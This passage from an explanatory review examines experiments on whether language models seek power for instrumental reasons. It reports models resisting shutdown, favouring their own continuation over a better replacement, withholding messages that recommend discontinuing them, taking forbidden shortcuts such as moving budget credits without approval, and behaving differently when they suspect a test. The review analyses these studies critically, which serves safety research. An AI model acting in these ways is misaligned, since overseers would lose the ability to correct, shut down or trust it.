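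In half of the runs, they also told the models that passing fewer than 70 percent of the tests would lead to termination. The threat didn't increase power-seeking overall. The judge flagged 2 percent of jobs without the threat and 1 percent with it. When the prompt also warned that people would review the work for shortcuts, the judge flagged 2.1 percent in both cases. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, did respond in a way that suggests a purpose. When it was just below the threshold, it often went back to repair jobs it had failed earlier, and wrote that it was doing so to get above 70 percent. It did this much more often under the threat. The behaviour was open and fairly harmless, but it depended on the consequence, as a plan would.

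### What the UK AI Security Institute varied

In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of what such behaviour depends on. The study placed 23 models in 11 office scenarios where they could do something people would disapprove of. In one, a model chooses which messages a chief executive should see, and one message recommends discontinuing the model. In another, it reviews security alerts, including one about an AI system copying itself out of the company. The researchers counted suppressing the message or failing to pass on the alert as unsanctioned behaviour. They had published their questions and planned analysis in advance.

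They varied twelve features of the scenarios independently. Six were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to an agent that acts for instrumental reasons.

| Strategic | Non-strategic |
|---|---|
| Whether the model has a stated goal | Instructions about avoiding misaligned behaviour |
| Whether its goal conflicts with what people want | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
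| Whether people plan to replace or restrict it | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | Date |
| Whether its reasoning is private | Name of the tag around its reasoning |

Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 samples and fitted the formula

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − c₂ − … − c₁₂))

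where b depends on the model and the scenario, and each c is the effect of one feature's current setting. Adding about 0.69 to the sum inside the formula doubles the odds of unsanctioned behaviour. That would raise a rate of 5 percent to nearly 10 percent, or a rate of 50 percent to 67 percent.

To compare the two groups of features, they measured how much each group improved the formula's fit to the data. Suppose the strategic features alone improve the fit by 60 units, the non-strategic ones alone by 50, and all twelve together by 100. The strategic features then contribute 60 units if they are added first and 50 if they are added second. The average is 55 units, so their share of the total improvement is 55 percent.

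The actual share was slightly over half. Most of the 17 models with enough data fell between 30 and 70 percent. When the researchers sorted the models into four groups by capability, they found no clear trend in how much the strategic features mattered.

But a strategic feature can influence a model without any planning. Giving the model a goal had one of the largest effects, but the goal was an instruction in the prompt. A model told to support whatever maximises business value may just be following that instruction when it withholds an email that seems bad for business. Järviniemi and colleagues say they didn't manage to build explicit models of what the language models believed or were trying to achieve, and that their results are therefore not direct evidence about instrumental convergence.

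### Goal conflict and whether the action would work

More capable models seemed to respond more strongly to a conflict between their goals and people's. This was the most consistent trend in the study, but it depended heavily on one scenario, in which a user asks an assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict. When there was one, they often asked the user to confirm the request first. This counted as unsanctioned because time was short, although an employee might do the same out of caution.

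Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the analysis without this scenario and three others in which the behaviour could have an innocent explanation. The effect of goal conflict shrank greatly among the more capable half of the models, and so did the share that strategic features explained. The trend is therefore weak evidence that capable models increasingly act on goals of their own.

The feature most relevant to planning is whether the unsanctioned action would work. In some versions of the email scenario, the user's calendar showed a meeting with the recipient later that day, so withholding the email wouldn't keep the message from getting through. A model that withheld the email to block the message should have stopped doing so in these versions. But across the study, this feature had only a small effect. The researchers took this as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by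 consequences and responded more to whatever stood out in the story.

The researchers caution that they don't know whether the models understood that the action would fail. They also note that the clues were often subtle, such as a calendar entry, whereas threats and goal conflicts could take up several paragraphs. The small effect could therefore mean that the models didn't plan, or that they planned with an inaccurate picture of the situation. The researchers also checked whether the feature mattered more when a model had a stated goal, when nobody would review its actions, or under particular instructions about reasoning, and found no significant differences.

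### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) made it much easier for agents to see that power-seeking would be useful. The agents worked in a computer terminal, where they could try the official way of doing a task and see whether it succeeded. In one of the seven tasks, a cloud service is about to run out of budget. The agent may scale the service down or ask for an extension, but it can also move credits from another team without the required approval. Other tasks offer shortcuts such as using an account with higher priority or changing the controls that will shut a machine down.

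Ten models did every task under eight conditions, three times each, for 1,680 runs in total. After each run, a program checked the computer's state to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut. After two corrections by hand, the count was 86 runs with a shortcut, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. The table shows the results for seven of the conditions.

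| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, with existential stakes added | 3 | 1.4% |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

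Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, and making an allowed shortcut useless lowered it by 7.6 points. Both changes are in the direction that planning predicts, and they are better evidence for it than the overall rate. But the useful and useless shortcuts were both allowed, so the second comparison doesn't show whether the agents broke rules only when it helped. Testing that would have required a condition in which a forbidden shortcut was useless.

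The lack of any effect from higher stakes is less surprising given that the official route was still open in those conditions. Across all the conditions with an open route, the agents completed 98.9 percent of the tasks. A planner has no reason to break a rule to complete a task it can finish honestly, however important the task is. Raising the stakes while blocking the official route would be a fairer test, but the experiment didn't include that combination.

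Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues judged that 83 of the 86 cases were shortcuts towards the task. The logs show that in 78 of these, the agent wrote something linking the shortcut to the task, and in 74 it tried the official route first. In the budget task, for example, GLM-5.1 scaled the service down, found that it was still 500 credits short, and took the credits from another team. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished.

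So the agents mostly turned to the shortcut after something else had failed. To do that, an agent has to predict to some extent what the shortcut will do, but it needs to plan very little in advance. An agent that planned further ahead might have collected spare credits before a shortfall. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no support for coherent strategic planning against users' intentions, though the short tasks gave the agents little opportunity for it.

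Usefulness had a clear effect here but only a small one in the UK study. This may be because an agent is unlikely to overlook that its official request has just failed, whereas a model can easily miss a calendar entry. Differences in the models and tasks could also explain the difference in results.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown that would have stopped them from finishing a set of maths problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a fuller version of the study, in which Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, kept working past the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the user told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok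 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction took priority over all others.

Thorstad gives four reasons for not drawing large conclusions from this: nothing in the task could cause serious harm, it was one study of one task, the behaviour came largely from Grok 4, and clearer instructions can remove it. The point about Grok 4 is true only of the versions with an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, since o3 and GPT-5 also resisted at very high rates without one.

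The evidence for his last point comes from Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 investigation that used a similar set-up. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with the shutdown in 1,000 runs of each version. A run counted as a failure to comply even if the model only paused to save its answers.

| Instruction to the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
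| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

The model had two conflicting instructions, to solve the problems and to let itself be shut down. When the instructions specified which took priority, it complied every time. The clarified instructions also stopped o3 and o4-mini from resisting shutdown.

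The last row works like the test with the pellets. After submitting its answers, a model has a reason to resist shutdown only if survival is a goal in itself, not just a means of finishing the task. All three models complied, which is good evidence against a strong preference for survival, at least in this setting. The result doesn't show whether resistance comes from planning or from instruction-following, because finishing the task removes both the benefit of staying on and the conflict between the instructions.

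A reader made a similar objection in the comments, arguing that the models did recognise that staying on would help with the task but gave more weight to explicit instructions. One of the investigators replied by distinguishing a narrow kind of instrumental convergence, in which a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, from a general tendency to preserve itself. He thought the narrow kind and instruction-following explained everything they had seen. The reader answered that the narrow kind was exactly what people had been worried about, since a model that reasons this way about one task can do so about many others.

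The reader seems right that staying on to finish some maths problems counts as instrumental power-seeking, even if the system cares about nothing else. If the models did reason this way, their plans were very short, since they needed to see only that a shutdown at the next step would stop the work. The investigators' caution is still reasonable, because the experiment can't show that the models reasoned this way rather than choosing between two instructions.

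In University of California research reported by Fortune (2026), models also acted to keep other models from being shut down. It's hard to see how this would help a model with its own task. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying the way people protect those they care about, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation requires a plan for gaining power.

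### Whether more reasoning makes it worse

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) found that giving a model more room to reason reduced power-seeking on a simple test, though it might be expected to increase power-seeking if that behavior comes from planning. The model saw the scores of two AI systems, one in use and one proposed as its replacement. The replacement was always better on average, by up to five percentage points. The model recommended one of the two systems twice, first in the role of the system in use and then in the role of the replacement. If it recommended its own system both times, its role had determined its recommendation.

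Most of the 23 models did this in more than 40 percent of the 1,000 scenarios. They often justified keeping the old system by inventing drawbacks to switching that they dismissed when given the other role. The table compares versions of the same model that reasoned for different lengths of time.

| Model | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.6% | 33.2% |
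| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% | 41.6% |

The bias looks more like a quick response to the role than the product of a plan. A lawyer might similarly argue for whichever client she had, and notice on reflection that the other side had a better case. The models went wrong mainly when they spoke for the system that faced replacement, since their recommendations in the role of the replacement mostly agreed with those of a neutral judge.

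This may not generalise. The pattern doesn't hold across models. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39.9 percent without extended reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 49.4 percent. A low score can also have causes other than good judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.5 percent, but in another test, which used real models' published results, it often agreed to be replaced by models that performed worse. The task also needed hardly any planning, because the prompt contained all the figures and asked for a single recommendation. Reasoning might reduce bias in a choice like this and still help an agent find a way to keep a server running.

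In SysAdmin, the judge flagged power-seeking in 8.7 percent of jobs that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1 percent of jobs that took five or fewer. But a job with 18 turns gives a model four or five times as many chances to overstep as a job with four, and Azarm and colleagues suspect that Gemini also hallucinated more on long jobs. Grok 4 Fast usually gave up on hard jobs after four or five turns, and the judge almost never flagged it. Persistence may therefore matter as much as foresight. All seven models ran at their default level of reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show what effect more reasoning would have had.

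Training by reinforcement learning could affect power-seeking separately from the amount of reasoning. In 2025, He, Li and colleagues created InstrumentalEval to test whether models trained this way, such as o1, are more likely to pursue instrumental goals than models trained mainly on human feedback. In one case, a model given the task of making money set out to copy itself. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues consider the test narrow and say it partly measures what models can do rather than what they tend to do. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of training, since o1 differs from older chat models in its abilities and in how long it reasons before answering.

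### The comparison with talking apes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, was repeating the mistakes of research on ape language. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams taught sign language to apes and reported remarkable results. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim mostly repeated signs until it got what it wanted.

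Summerfield and colleagues argued that research on AI scheming relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked hypotheses and control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described models in terms of beliefs and desires without good reason. They pointed out that in the famous report of GPT-4 trying to hire and deceive a worker on the website TaskRabbit, a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the browsing. They also compared the shutdown experiments to telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. The model might waver between the two, they argued, but nobody would see that as a threat to humanity.

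Later studies have answered part of this criticism. Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at the same institute, cite it as a reason for their more systematic design. They also tried to avoid what they call circular analysis. If researchers rewrite a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, then remove the threat, the rate of misbehaviour may fall just because they had picked the one version that happened to work with the threat in place. Järviniemi and colleagues faced this problem because their first scenarios typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so they tested their changes on random combinations of the twelve features and on randomly chosen models.

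They also defend searching for bad behaviour when the aim is only to show that a safeguard can fail. A single clear case can show that, although it doesn't show how common the behaviour is. The dessert comparison is a fair point about causes but a weaker one about risk, because an agent that wavers between two instructions while controlling a real server can do serious damage. Google DeepMind's team made a similar distinction, describing their results as a sign of accident risk rather than of models with their own agenda.

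The criticism about theory still stands. Researchers can now say fairly precisely which changes to a scenario raise or lower the rate of bad behaviour, but they have not agreed on which changes would show that a model had planned that behaviour.

### When models suspect a test

Models may behave differently when they suspect a test. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini's written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33 percent of the runs in which it failed to comply at once. When it had been warned about the shutdown in advance, the figure was 89 percent of such runs. Whenever Gemini suspected this, the suspicion may have *increased* its resistance, because it took getting round the shutdown to be the real challenge.

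Models can also look better when they suspect they are being tested. In the UK study, Claude Opus 4.5 suspected or was convinced that it was in a test in 30 percent of the transcripts checked. Migliarini and colleagues told both versions of Qwen3-30B that they were being evaluated. The reasoning version's bias fell from 33.2 to 19.7 percent, while the other version's hardly changed. The researchers took this as a sign that reasoning models adapt to tests, but the fall could be chance, because the reasoning version's score normally varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 15 points.

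If a model infers that it may be in a test, a low rate of power-seeking could mean that it has no tendency to seek power, or that it plans well enough to wait until the test is over.

More realistic tests reduce the problem but leave less behaviour to study. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in 11 of 1,680 runs. Elstner describes a study of scheming in four realistic settings that varied the stakes, the oversight and how much the agent could influence the outcome. The models almost never schemed, apart from Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which did so 3 percent of the time in one setting. Prompts the researchers wrote to encourage agency could raise the rate a lot, but prompts taken from real products rarely did.

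### Planning depth and world knowledge

No published experiment on language models seems to have varied planning depth and world knowledge separately. The UK study changed the scenario and compared models of different capability, but a more capable model usually both plans better and knows more. Instrumental Choices varied whether a shortcut worked but did not vary whether the agent knew that it would. Varying the amount of reasoning comes closest to varying planning, but a model that reasons for longer also has more time to recall facts, notice clues and suspect that it is being tested.

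Farquhar and colleagues separated the effects of knowledge and planning in their grid with the camera, but this is harder with a language model, which has already read about passwords, budgets and off switches. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing a computer system with its own rules. They would give some agents a document explaining that a certain permission lets a job survive the nightly restart, and withhold it from others. Within each group, some agents would choose one step at a time, while others could compare whole sequences of steps before acting. The permission would have to be useless until several steps later, so that only an agent that looked ahead would have a reason to ask for it early.

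If agents with the document asked for the permission even when they chose one step at a time, knowledge would explain most of the behavior. If they asked for it only when they could also compare sequences, both knowledge and the ability to compare sequences would be necessary in that setting. If agents without the document asked for it just as often, the cause would probably be a general habit of collecting permissions, which the researchers could check by making the permission useless and seeing whether agents still asked for it.
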